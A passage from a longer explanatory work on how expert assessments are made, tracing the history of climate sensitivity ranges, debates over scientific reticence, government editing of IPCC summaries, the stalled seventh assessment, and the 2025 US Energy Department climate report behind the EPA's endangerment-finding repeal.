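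The committee settled on 3 degrees Celsius, give or take 1.5. According to a widely repeated account, one of the two main models warmed by about 2 degrees and the other by about 4, and Charney added half a degree at each end. The IPCC kept the resulting range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees in its first three assessments. It raised the lower end to 2 degrees in 2007 and returned it to 1.5 in 2013.

Part of the reason is physical. Without any feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 1.2 degrees. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. If the feedbacks together return a fraction *f* of each degree of warming as further warming, the total is:

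warming = 1.2 ÷ (1 − *f*)

With *f* at 0.6, the answer is 3 degrees. It falls to 2.4 if *f* is 0.5, but rises to 4 if *f* is 0.7 and to 6 if *f* is 0.8. Underestimating *f* therefore lowers the answer much less than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. Knutti and Hegerl concluded that high values are fundamentally hard to rule out because of the physics of the response and uncertainty about how strongly people have heated the planet so far.

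Physics explains why the range stayed wide, but not why its endpoints stayed the same while the models and data changed. In 1998, van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley offered a social explanation. They described the range as an "anchoring device" that held together groups who needed it for different purposes. Climate modellers could compare their results with it, and policy analysts could use it to convert a carbon dioxide concentration into a temperature. A new range would have disrupted the work of all these groups.

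Scientists therefore kept the numbers but let their meaning shift so that new ideas could fit inside the old range. The IPCC later treated that range as "likely" in the calibrated sense, which the Charney committee had never done. Van der Sluijs and colleagues called this an implicit social contract, because people could all use "the same" concept while tacitly meaning different things by it. In *Boundary objects*, Lahn treats climate sensitivity as an especially stable boundary object, a concept that several communities share but each uses in its own way.

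Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, gave a more generous explanation for the range's stability in Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate climate sensitivity*. He said the 1979 committee had known too little to justify its range and should have made it much wider. In his view, scientists learned a great deal over the following decades but also learned how uncertain they should have been, and the two roughly cancelled out, so 1.5 to 4.5 degrees remained defensible. His account can be true alongside that of van der Sluijs and colleagues, who explain why people were glad to keep the range.

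### What finally narrowed the range

In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom of its range for climate sensitivity, partly because new studies that combined simple models with the temperature record pointed to lower values. Some of these estimates appeared to conflict with evidence from more detailed models. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) noted that the IPCC's timetable left little opportunity to resolve the conflict. The IPCC did not give a best estimate that year.

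So researchers did the work outside the IPCC. The World Climate Research Programme had made clouds and climate sensitivity one of its priorities, and in 2015 around 30 specialists met at a workshop to plan a better approach. In 2020 a group led by Steven Sherwood and Mark Webb published a 92-page assessment of climate sensitivity alone. In the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *The newest IPCC report*, Jochem Marotzke, who co-led a chapter of the 2021 IPCC report, credits this paper with most of the momentum.

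Sherwood, Webb and their colleagues used three kinds of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, temperatures measured since the nineteenth century, and traces of much older climates. They used Bayesian statistics to combine them, multiplying together how well each possible amount of warming fits each kind of evidence. For example, if 5 degrees fits each kind half as well as 3 degrees does, the three together make 5 degrees one-eighth as plausible relative to 3 as it was before (½ × ½ × ½). As with the backup pumps in the reactor study, the multiplication works only if the errors are independent. If one mistake distorts all three kinds of evidence, the range comes out too narrow.

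They also left out the sensitivities that large climate models produce, so scientists could later use the result to check those models. They set out their assumptions so readers could judge whether they would have made the same choices. They found a less than 5 per cent chance that sensitivity was below 2 degrees, and a 6 to 18 per cent chance that it was above 4.5.

In 2021 the IPCC's authors gave a best estimate of 3 degrees and a likely range of 2.5 to 4, half as wide as before. The sequence of events supports Marotzke's account, though he had reason to be pleased with the outcome because he had helped choose WCRP's priorities years earlier. The IPCC authors could adopt a narrower range because other scientists had already reconciled the evidence in a form they could cite. According to Stewart, *Discerning Experts* recommends relaxing the IPCC's strict division between reviewing knowledge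 and producing it, so that assessors can do more of this reconciling themselves.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues argued in a 2013 paper that climate scientists understate more often than they exaggerate, especially in large assessments, although people who doubt climate change often accuse them of the opposite. The researchers claimed that scientists demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and so "err on the side of least drama".

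Their evidence came mainly from comparing earlier projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. In 2007 Arctic summer sea ice shrank much faster than in any of the models that the IPCC had assessed. Rainfall had become heavier in wet regions faster than predicted. Frozen Arctic soils hold more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, and no IPCC projection had allowed for its release as they thaw.

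Brysse and colleagues traced the bias to the values of science. Scientists prize restraint, and a colleague who makes a dramatic claim risks looking emotional or naive. Statistical convention also treats a false alarm as worse than a missed effect. James Hansen had already written about "scientific reticence" in 2007. He thought that field glaciologists were reporting changes in the ice well, and that the problem was in turning their data into conclusions for the public. He later suggested that scientists fear "crying wolf" more immediately than "fiddling while Rome burns".

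Public attacks can also make scientists more cautious about issuing warnings. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, no hole appeared, and conservative newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

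Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, scientists' best guesses had been worse than the published ones. Neil Harris, who had contributed to two IPCC reports, said that each report had underplayed the more extreme possibilities. He attributed this partly to the way the fossil fuel industry had vilified Ben Santer, lead author of a chapter in the 1995 report. These recollections from two ozone specialists are useful evidence about motives, but they cannot show how much any particular number changed.

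Brysse and colleagues thought politics alone could not explain the pattern, because the IPCC draws its authors from many countries. They pointed to the debate about whether a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, in which no industry had anything to lose. Many geologists resisted the idea, and one palaeontologist suggested that his colleagues preferred whichever explanation caused "minimum astonishment".

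### Temperature, and the charge of selected examples

The temperature record is harder to explain with the theory. Global warming is the IPCC's most prominent forecast, so a general habit of restraint should have made its warming projections too low. But Brysse and colleagues themselves say that the 1990 report projected more warming than occurred, and that the next three reports, taken together, were about right.

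Roger Pielke Jr., a science policy scholar at the University of Colorado, noted on his blog that recent temperatures were at the low end of the newest models' projections (Pielke 2013). The comparison was a weak test because it covered a short period of slow warming, and later record-warm years closed much of the gap. But it did show that scientists' projections could look too dramatic for a while.

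His main objection was that Brysse and colleagues had too few examples. He put the number of findings in the 2007 report alone at 2,744, and argued that one could easily pick others that supported the opposite conclusion. In *Science is the Shortcut*, his post on the paper, he reduced its evidence to eleven cases and counted five accurate projections, one overestimate and five underestimates.

Pielke counted all four temperature projections as accurate, but the paper describes the 1990 one as too high. Correcting this gives four accurate projections, two overestimates and five underestimates. If errors were equally likely in either direction, at least five out of seven would be underestimates about 23 per cent of the time, so the pattern could easily be chance. The cases also overlap, since successive sea-level projections shared some of the same faults. The thawing soils case is an omission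 that nobody had yet compared with an outcome. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that they had examined only a small part of climate projections, ones they considered especially prominent in public debate.

The IPCC also made errors that overstated the danger. Robert Watson, a former chair of the IPCC, said in 2010 that the mistakes then coming to light in the 2007 report all seemed to make climate change look more serious. The best known, a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, appeared in Working Group II's volume on impacts, whereas Brysse and colleagues wrote mostly about Working Group I. Physical scientists may have been too cautious while contributors to other parts of the same assessment were too credulous.

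Climate sensitivity is another test, with mixed results. In 2021 the bottom of the range rose by one degree while the top fell by only half a degree, so earlier authors had allowed for lower, more reassuring values than later evidence supported. However, Brysse and colleagues had also complained that the 2007 authors gave little emphasis to a study that found a nearly 5 per cent chance of more than 8 degrees. By 2021 the IPCC's "very likely" range was 2 to 5 degrees, which made the 2007 authors' restraint look sensible.

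Most of these cases can be explained more simply by scientists' tendency to leave out what they cannot model. Several of the omitted processes, such as faster ice flow and the release of carbon from thawing soils, would have made the outlook worse. Temperature projections did better because the models already included most of what mattered over a few decades. A dislike of drama may still play a part by making it easier to leave a frightening process out. Readers can check for omissions by looking at which processes a published range excludes and whether including them would raise or lower the estimate.

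## How governments revise the climate panel's summaries

IPCC authors choose the numerical ranges, but they have to defend the wording of the summary for policymakers in front of government delegates. Governments also influence a report much earlier, starting with the decision to write it.

### From outline to approval

Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting that drafts an outline. Governments then decide whether they want the report and agree its scope, chapters, schedule and budget. They argue about vocabulary even at this stage. According to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" in outlines. After a meeting in Hangzhou in early 2025, IPCC vice-chair Diána Ürge-Vorsatz complained that delegates had challenged, replaced or deleted both "fossil fuel" and "Paris Agreement" in the working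 documents (Portfolio, *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek*, 2025). An approved outline still leaves authors a good deal of freedom within each chapter.

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the bureau of each working group, a committee that governments elect, selects them. It must balance scientific views, regions and gender, and normally includes at least two authors from developing countries in each team.

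The authors' first draft goes to outside experts, who normally have eight weeks to comment. The second goes to both experts and governments for at least eight weeks, and governments also comment on the draft summary. Two to four review editors who did not write the chapter oversee each chapter's review. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. De Pryck found that authors use governments' comments to predict which sentences will cause trouble and make sure they can defend each one. Some authors censor themselves, while others keep such sentences and prepare to argue for them.

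Governments "approve" the summary line by line but "accept" the long chapters as a whole, so political scrutiny is closest for a few dozen pages out of a thousand or more.

### What delegates can change and authors can refuse

An approval session usually lasts a week, or two if held online. The chair opens a sentence or figure for discussion, delegates ask for changes, and the authors suggest wording that still fits the evidence. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they may form a "huddle" with the authors at the back of the room. If many are unhappy, the chair sets up a contact group led by two delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The result goes back to the full meeting, where silence counts as agreement.

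Delegates can ask for a clearer sentence, a caveat, a different emphasis or a deletion. De Pryck, who observed the panel's sessions between 2014 and 2022, thought most comments improved the text, although some were political and a small group of countries did most of the talking. Governments cannot in practice rewrite a finding against the authors' will, because the panel would then face severe criticism.

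The scientists' best defence against government changes is the underlying report. *A Model at its Limits* (Bremer and Wagner, 2025) draws on interviews with nine IPCC contributors, who agreed that the summary cannot include a statement that has no basis in the chapters or contradicts them. Physical scientists in particular thought that this rule blocked attempts to weaken the summary. But the rule protects accuracy better than completeness, because a government that wants a true sentence removed does not have to show that anything is wrong with it. Bremer and Wagner noted that delegates ask for deletions more often than for additions.

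When no wording satisfies everyone, the rules allow a footnote that records the disagreement. Few governments want the summary to name them as objectors, so they usually put their reservations in the minutes. They can also agree to drop the passage. Authors can resist changes by threatening to leave. The philosopher John Broome recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report. After the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

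### "Discernible human influence"

In November 1995, delegates met in Madrid to approve the physical science summary of the IPCC's second assessment. They had to decide how strongly to say that people were already changing the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted a weaker statement than the authors did. Participants recall going through many adjectives for the human influence, including "appreciable", before Bert Bolin, the panel's chair, proposed "discernible". The delegates approved the wording "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate".

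The later public dispute concerned Chapter 8, which contained the evidence for that sentence. Its lead author, Ben Santer, revised the chapter after the Madrid meeting. The October draft had ended with a summary in which the authors wrote that no study had clearly attributed the observed changes to greenhouse gases, and that the best answer to when scientists would identify a human effect was "We do not know". The published chapter had no closing summary, and its authors wrote that the evidence, taken together with physical understanding, pointed towards a discernible human influence.

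In 1996 the Global Climate Coalition, which represented oil, coal and car companies, accused Santer of removing scientific doubts for political reasons. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". Santer and his colleagues replied that they had dropped the closing section because no other chapter had one, and that the other changes answered comments from reviewers and from delegates in Madrid. Before the meeting, the US government had asked authors not to finalize the chapters until after the discussion.

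The revision made the chapter sound more confident, and reviewers did not see the final wording before publication. But the published chapter still said that few scientists would claim to have attributed the change to people unambiguously. The governments that pressed hardest in Madrid had wanted a weaker conclusion, so it is hard to believe that politicians forced a stronger one on the scientists.

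Critics had better reason to object to the timing, because the authors finished the chapter after governments had approved the summary. IPCC rules still allow authors to change an accepted chapter to match the approved summary. This keeps the two documents consistent, but it exposes authors to the suspicion that Santer faced.

De Pryck cites research documenting many attempts by Saudi Arabia and the United States, in the panel's early years, to focus the debate on uncertainty. John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group, made too strong a claim when he later maintained that nobody had ever changed a summary for political or ideological reasons. The scientists could defend the word "discernible", but it was also a compromise between governments.

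### Himalayan glaciers and the year 2035

The mistaken claim about Himalayan glaciers was in a part of the 2007 report that governments had not approved line by line. The chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood of the glaciers disappearing by 2035, "and perhaps sooner", if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. According to the next sentence, their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The two predictions contradict each other, and the starting figure was more than ten times the true area of ice in the Himalayas.

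The authors cited a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 *New Scientist* article about an Indian glaciologist's views. The area figures seem to come from a 1996 study of glaciers outside the polar regions, which gave the year as 2350. During the review, Japan's government asked how certain the claim was, and another reviewer pointed out the contradiction. The authors left the passage largely as it was.

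In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper disputing that the glaciers would melt so quickly. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Glaciologists also disputed the claim, since ice hundreds of metres thick could not melt in a few decades. In January 2010 the IPCC acknowledged that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that its authors had not applied the panel's standards properly. The panel stood by its broader conclusion that glaciers would shrink faster during the century, reducing water supplies.

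The IPCC then invited the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review its procedures, as Hicks and Ward, in *IPCC report writing process*, recount. The council's committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported at the end of August 2010. It judged that the assessment process had worked well overall, but that the panel had not kept up with the growing size and public importance of its task. Its main recommendations were:

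- Review editors should make sure that authors deal properly with reviewers' comments.
- Authors should give numerical probabilities only when they have enough evidence, and should explain how they reached them.
- The panel should enforce its rules on sources that have not gone through peer review.
- Governments should send written comments on a summary before the approval session, to save time and limit political interference.
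- The panel should adopt a policy on conflicts of interest and a faster way to correct errors.

The panel changed its procedures at several meetings from 2011 onwards. Its decisions in Kampala covered the review process and the approval sessions, among other matters (IPCC, 2011). The 2013 procedures include a protocol for possible errors, and under the current rules on literature, newspapers and magazines are not generally valid sources.

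The new rules would make it hard for an author to cite *New Scientist* for the 2035 date. A report from an environmental group may still qualify if the authors justify its use, so avoiding a similar error depends largely on whether they check where its numbers come from. Line-by-line approval might have caught the error, because some government would probably have asked for the evidence. But delegates need a week to approve a few dozen pages this way, so they could not do the same for whole volumes.

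### The missing income groups

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary on how to limit climate change. The draft included figures showing greenhouse gas emissions for countries grouped by income. Emissions had grown fastest in the upper-middle-income group, which includes China.

The objections came mainly from developing countries. The 1992 UN climate convention divides the world into industrialised countries and the rest, and only the industrialised countries had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. A chart that separated middle-income from poor countries could have supported demands that middle-income countries take on more obligations.

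Governments removed figures on emissions by income group from the summary. The published version shows global emissions by type of gas and by economic sector. The income-group figures remained in the underlying report and its technical summary, which governments had not edited line by line.

Governments also cut much of the text on international cooperation, including a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on that subject, complained that governments had removed nearly three-quarters of the draft section. De Pryck reports that frustrated authors spoke of a summary by policymakers rather than for them.

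The delegates argued that no way of grouping countries is neutral, and some of the authors agreed. A chart of recent emissions by income draws attention to China, while a chart of all emissions since 1850, or of emissions per person, draws attention to the United States and Europe. The data were correct under every grouping, so the authors could not settle the matter by pointing to the chapters, as they had in Madrid. The summary could have shown several groupings side by side. Governments instead removed the figures, which left their own ministers with less information about a question they were about to negotiate.

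### Does approval weaken findings or commit governments?

IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri told a UN summit in 2009 that all governments had approved the panel's latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". This ownership is the main argument for approval, because a minister who disputes a finding in climate negotiations has to explain why the country's own delegates agreed to it. The UN biodiversity panel and the UN Environment Programme have adopted similar procedures, and some researchers have proposed an AI panel modelled on the IPCC.

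Governments sometimes limit what their approval commits them to. After governments approved the 2018 report on 1.5 degrees of warming, the United States had a statement added to the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's climate summit, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to "welcome" the report. According to The Conversation's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC*, they were concerned that their approval would look like support for the 1.5-degree goal. These objections suggest that governments think approval carries weight. Campaigners have also begun to use approved summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate change.

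Critics reply that governments reach this agreement by using vague language. Some researchers describe the results as "least-common denominator generalities", and De Pryck adds that governments are unlikely to accept statements that could weaken their position in UN talks. Hannah Hughes, a scholar of international politics, argues in *Politics of approval* that the political struggle over climate change in the IPCC is most visible in the approval session, because ministers' speeches and news reports use the sentences and figures approved there. She also sees the outline, the nomination of authors and the government review as earlier opportunities to influence the text. Comparing the draft and approved summaries would therefore miss sentences that authors never wrote because they expected objections.

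Which reading fits better seems to depend on the subject. Findings about the physical climate survive approval fairly well, since authors can defend them by citing the underlying chapters, and governments then find them hard to disown. Findings about who has caused emissions, or which treaties have worked, are much more likely to be removed. The favourable evidence from Bremer and Wagner also comes mostly from physical science. Five of their nine interviewees had worked on the physical science reports, and six were based in Europe.

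Several researchers have suggested giving more prominence to the chapters and technical summaries, which governments have toned down less. Others have proposed moving the most political questions to a separate process outside government control. Both changes would keep more of the content, but a text that governments have not approved would bind them less.

### More studies than authors can read

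Authors also leave research out because there is too much to read. Al Khourdajie found that the IPCC now cites a much smaller share of climate research than it did in its first assessment. The panel has responded by recruiting more people. Hicks and Ward counted 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors for the 2013 physical science report alone.

Bremer and Wagner note that selection on this scale gives authors room for interpretation, for example to hint that some policies are more adequate than others. Approval cannot easily correct a poor selection. A delegate may notice that a summary ignores a region or a problem, but the authors can add only what the chapters support. If they overlooked the relevant studies two years earlier, it is too late to include them.

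Developing countries have long argued that IPCC reports neglect their perspectives, partly because their researchers have less money to produce peer-reviewed studies. In October 2026 governments agreed on a process for the appropriate use of artificial intelligence in IPCC work, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). AI tools could help authors search more of the literature, but it would still lack the studies that were never done for want of money.

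### The stalled seventh assessment

Governments have not yet agreed when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment, although authors are already drafting them. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, told Reuters that such decisions usually take "a matter of minutes" (*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*, 2026). This time governments failed to agree at six meetings in a row, from Istanbul in early 2024 to Addis Ababa in October 2026.

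They disagree about the global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of collective progress. The second stocktake ends at the UN climate summit in late 2028. In Addis Ababa the delegates reduced seven proposed timetables to four, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Limiting climate change |
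|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in time for the summit, because negotiators would otherwise rely on assessments from 2021 and 2022. Saudi Arabia, India and Russia want the second and third reports in 2029. They argue that a shorter schedule would overload reviewers and exclude scientists from poorer countries. Kenya and China have also asked for more time.

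Supporters of a 2028 finish suspect that oil producers are trying to avoid pressure to cut emissions. Russia's economy ministry called this a "deliberate misrepresentation" and warned that matching the reports to UN negotiations would threaten the panel's independence. The concern about developing countries' participation is real, and Kenya has no obvious oil interest to protect. Yet many of the poorest countries want the faster timetable. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reported that Zambia thought the panel could meet the 2028 date and still include developing countries if it avoided overlapping reviews and gave those countries more support. Even under the faster options, the second and third reports would miss the stocktake's technical phase, which closes in June 2028.

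A funding shortage has made the dispute more serious. The United States, the IPCC's largest funder, left the organisation in January 2026. The October meeting ended without a budget or a timetable, leaving the panel in a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). At a resumed online session in December, governments agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. They also postponed funding for some of the meetings authors need to prepare the main reports, according to UA.News' *Grupa klimatyczna ONZ odroczyła finansowanie kluczowych spotkań* (2026).

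The IPCC announced that it could continue work on all its planned reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Vautard called this "misleading" because the work would go on only "under very difficult conditions". Jim Skea, the panel's chair, had said in April that publishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026.

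## The US Energy Department's 2025 climate report

In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers to write a critical review of climate science. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited their report when it proposed to stop regulating greenhouse gases from vehicles, but no longer relied on it when it carried out the proposal in February 2026. Unlike the IPCC's authors, the members of Wright's Climate Working Group were all chosen by one official, and they worked in private. Anyone could look up the published research they reviewed, but critics could not join the group or read its draft before the EPA used it.

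### The endangerment finding

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must limit a pollutant from new vehicles if it judges that the pollutant contributes to air pollution that endangers public health or welfare. The agency at first refused to regulate greenhouse gases. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected the agency's reasons and, according to the legal news service Mondaq, directed it to decide the question based on the science. In its endangerment finding of December 2009, the EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases, including carbon dioxide and methane, endanger public health and welfare.

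Federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles depended on the finding, though it sets no limits itself. The EPA had also made similar findings for power plants and for oil and gas facilities. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, which tracks the litigation, expected the rules for those industries to have the same outcome as the vehicle rules.

Officials can usually choose not to act on an alarming risk assessment. The Clean Air Act removes that choice once the EPA finds that greenhouse gases are dangerous, so an administration that wants to drop the limits on them has to challenge the finding. It can argue that the gases are less dangerous than the EPA thought in 2009, which requires a new assessment, or that Congress never gave the EPA power to regulate them, which is mainly a legal argument. The EPA proposed both arguments but kept only the second.

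### Five authors

EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin announced in March 2025 that he intended to repeal the 2009 endangerment finding, according to National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). The EPA called this a reconsideration and cited sixteen years of change in science, technology and economics, on which it had never asked for public comment. That would be a fair reason to look at the evidence again.

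The government already had a recent assessment of how climate change affects the United States, the National Climate Assessment, last published in 2023. It goes through several rounds of review by agency experts, public comment and a published review by the National Academies (Duffy, 2026, *Internal DOE Documents Confirm Climate Report Was Created to Justify Administration Policy*). The administration removed the assessment from government websites and, in April 2025, dismissed the several hundred scientists who had volunteered to write the next edition. Officials who can replace a report's authors do not have to negotiate its wording with them, as IPCC delegates do.

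Wright chose five people known for disagreeing with mainstream climate assessments: John Christy and Roy Spencer, who study satellite temperature records; Judith Curry, who had criticised the IPCC's handling of Antarctic ice; the physicist Steven Koonin; and the economist Ross McKitrick. The department published their report on 29 July 2025, the same day the EPA proposed to repeal the endangerment finding. The report played down the risks and severity of climate change. *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA* (Chemnick, 2025) states that the EPA cited the report 28 times.

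Five people who broadly agree can write quickly, because nobody on the team objects. Objections have to come from reviewers, whose comments the authors can reject. On a team with mixed views, the same critic would be a co-author, and the others would need that person's consent to publish. The two teams could produce very different reports from the same studies.

Supporters of the group think the mainstream assessments are the unbalanced ones. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, a blog post supporting the repeal, Menton (2026) called the five authors some of the top people in the field and complained that other climate scientists had tried to "cancel" them. The authors wrote in their preface that nobody in the government had editorial control over the text. A department spokeswoman told Chemnick that the group's purpose was "to catalyze broader discussion" about what is and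 is not known in climate science.

A dissenting review can be useful in a discussion, but the EPA took its scientific case almost entirely from this report. The agency said almost nothing about why it preferred one review by five people to the many larger assessments available.

### Comments after the fact

The Energy Department took comments on the report until 2 September and received nearly 350. It described the July version as a draft and said the comment period served as the peer review that federal rules require for important scientific reports. But the EPA had already used the draft. The FDA's sulfite panel had revised its advice after hearing from critics, but Wright disbanded his group before it could do the same. The department would not tell Chemnick whether it planned to answer the comments or publish a final report.

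The National Academies responded to the EPA's proposal with their own 135-page review, published in mid-September. It concluded that the evidence linking emissions to public harm had grown stronger since 2009. They finished it in under two months, partly because they didn't need anyone's permission to see the research.

The Academies' review also carried legal weight, because the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to disclose their findings when it makes rules. The Act has no such requirement for the findings of Wright's group. Jody Freeman, a professor at Harvard Law School, predicted that the EPA would drop its scientific argument. If the agency kept it, she said, it would risk a court finding that it had ignored overwhelming evidence.

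### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 so that private interests could not steer policy through advice given in secret. When a federal agency sets up a group of outsiders to advise it, the Act requires that:

- the members represent a fair balance of views, and whoever appointed them does not unduly influence their advice;
- the group holds its meetings in public;
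- the public can see its records.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, two campaigning groups, sued in August 2025. The department replied that the Federal Advisory Committee Act did not apply, because it exempts groups that only exchange facts or information with officials. The department therefore had a legal reason to present the report as science rather than policy advice, since the group that wrote it would not then need a balanced membership. Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee, rejected the argument in September. He found that the report offered "advice or recommendations for a renewed approach to climate policy".

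Young did not stop the EPA from using the report, however. In October he paused the case because of a government shutdown, while the campaigners complained that the EPA was "racing" to finish the repeal (Clark, 2025, *Judge pauses legal battle over DOE climate report*). In December the Justice Department stopped contesting the claim against the Energy Department, and Young ordered the release of the group's records within two weeks (Clark, 2025, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). On 30 January 2026 he ruled that the group had not been exempt from the Act (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares*). His judgment declared that it had broken the Act's rules on meetings, records and balance.

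By then the group had been gone for months, so it was too late to add members or open its meetings. Curry conceded that the department "really didn't dot all the I's and cross the T's" when it set the group up. The breach was more than a paperwork error, though, because balanced membership and open meetings would have exposed the five to people who disagreed while they were still writing. After publication, the Act could still compel the release of the group's records, which turned out to matter more than the judgment.

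### What the emails show

The department had told the authors that their text would serve as a technical support document for a new rule on vehicle emissions. One author hoped that it would supply enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the 2009 reasoning into question, and had the impression that the lawyers thought they could win without the science. Duffy, a climate scientist who worked in the Biden White House, published these extracts on the blog of one of the groups that had sued, so his selection is bound to be unfavourable. But two reporters at E&E News, an energy news service, also concluded from the emails that the five authors' job was to give the EPA a scientific record for its repeal.

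Writing for a particular decision is normal in regulatory science. The sulfite panel did it too, but the FDA had not announced its answer beforehand. Whitehouse (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Zeldin that the outcome looked "predetermined" because Zeldin kept describing repeal as the goal rather than as a question to examine. The dates support Whitehouse, since Zeldin declared his intention in March and the draft that the EPA used is dated 27 May.

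The records also show that the department's own staff had about two days, one of them a Sunday, to review a 149-page technical report. The official who coordinated this internal review told the authors that it was "partly a CYA exercise" (one meant to protect the department from blame), and expected them to reject most of the comments.

The reviewers called passages "misleading" 29 times. The authors changed the text in nine of those cases. They may sometimes have had good reasons for leaving the rest alone, since reviewers can be wrong. But Wright's group, unlike the National Climate Assessment and the IPCC, had no review editors.

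The EPA has denied any involvement in the group's work. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Climate Working Group Sham* (2026) called the emails "indisputable proof" that the agency had colluded with the authors. The emails were between the authors and political appointees at the Energy Department, so they are indirect evidence about the EPA. Better evidence is the EPA's own proposal, in which the agency wrote that it had "reviewed and relied upon" the draft of 27 May, two months before the public saw any version. This is hard to reconcile with a complete denial, but it doesn't show that the EPA directed what the draft said. In the passages that Duffy quotes, nobody from the EPA tells the authors what to conclude.

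### Repeal without the report

The Environmental Defense Fund sent the records to the EPA in January and asked it to withdraw the proposal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Green Group Moves to Quash Upcoming Endangerment Rule* (2026). The agency had by then received more than 570,000 comments, JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA’s Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* reported. On 12 February 2026, the EPA repealed the 2009 endangerment finding and all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It said in a footnote that it would not rely on the Energy Department's group or its report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters".

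The final rule rests on the law instead. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*, pick out three main arguments:

- "Air pollution" in the Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects, which leaves out greenhouse gases.
- The EPA should issue an endangerment finding only together with the standards it leads to, so that it can consider their cost.
- It cannot judge the danger of climate change as a whole without asking how much the vehicles in question contribute.

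The EPA responded to the National Academies' review by saying that the repeal was a matter of statutory interpretation and therefore outside the Academies' purview. In the 1970s, the agency had similarly declared part of its ozone dispute a policy matter.

Texas A&M climate scientist Andrew Dessler thought the EPA dropped the report because it couldn't defend it, according to *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision*, an Inside Climate News story reposted on e-mc2.gr. The lawsuit and the Academies' review had made the report harder to defend, but the EPA also had little to gain from keeping it. Tom Lorenzen, a lawyer whom Chemnick interviewed, noted that courts defer to agencies on science. If the EPA won on the science, the next administration could reverse the finding again and receive the same deference, whereas a ruling that the Act does not cover greenhouse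 gases would bind every later administration. The advisory committee law may therefore have hastened a decision that the EPA's lawyers already had good reason to make.

President Trump announced that the repeal would save $1.3 trillion. The EPA's analysis supports that figure but also estimates almost $1.5 trillion in costs up to 2055, mostly for fuel, repairs, insurance and traffic, excluding any harm to the climate or to health. If fuel prices are lower than forecast, the repeal would instead produce a net saving of $250 billion. Like the reactor study's comparison with meteorites, the publicized figure left out information that was available in the full document.

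### Modelling that arrived after the comments closed

The EPA still relied on science for part of its case. It argued that regulating vehicles would be futile because the effect on the climate would be too small to matter. As Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) observes, that is a scientific conclusion. In the proposal, the EPA had relied on Wright's group to support this claim. For the final rule, it ran four models with inputs it chose itself, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Notice of Intent to Sue to Compel Agency Action* (2026).

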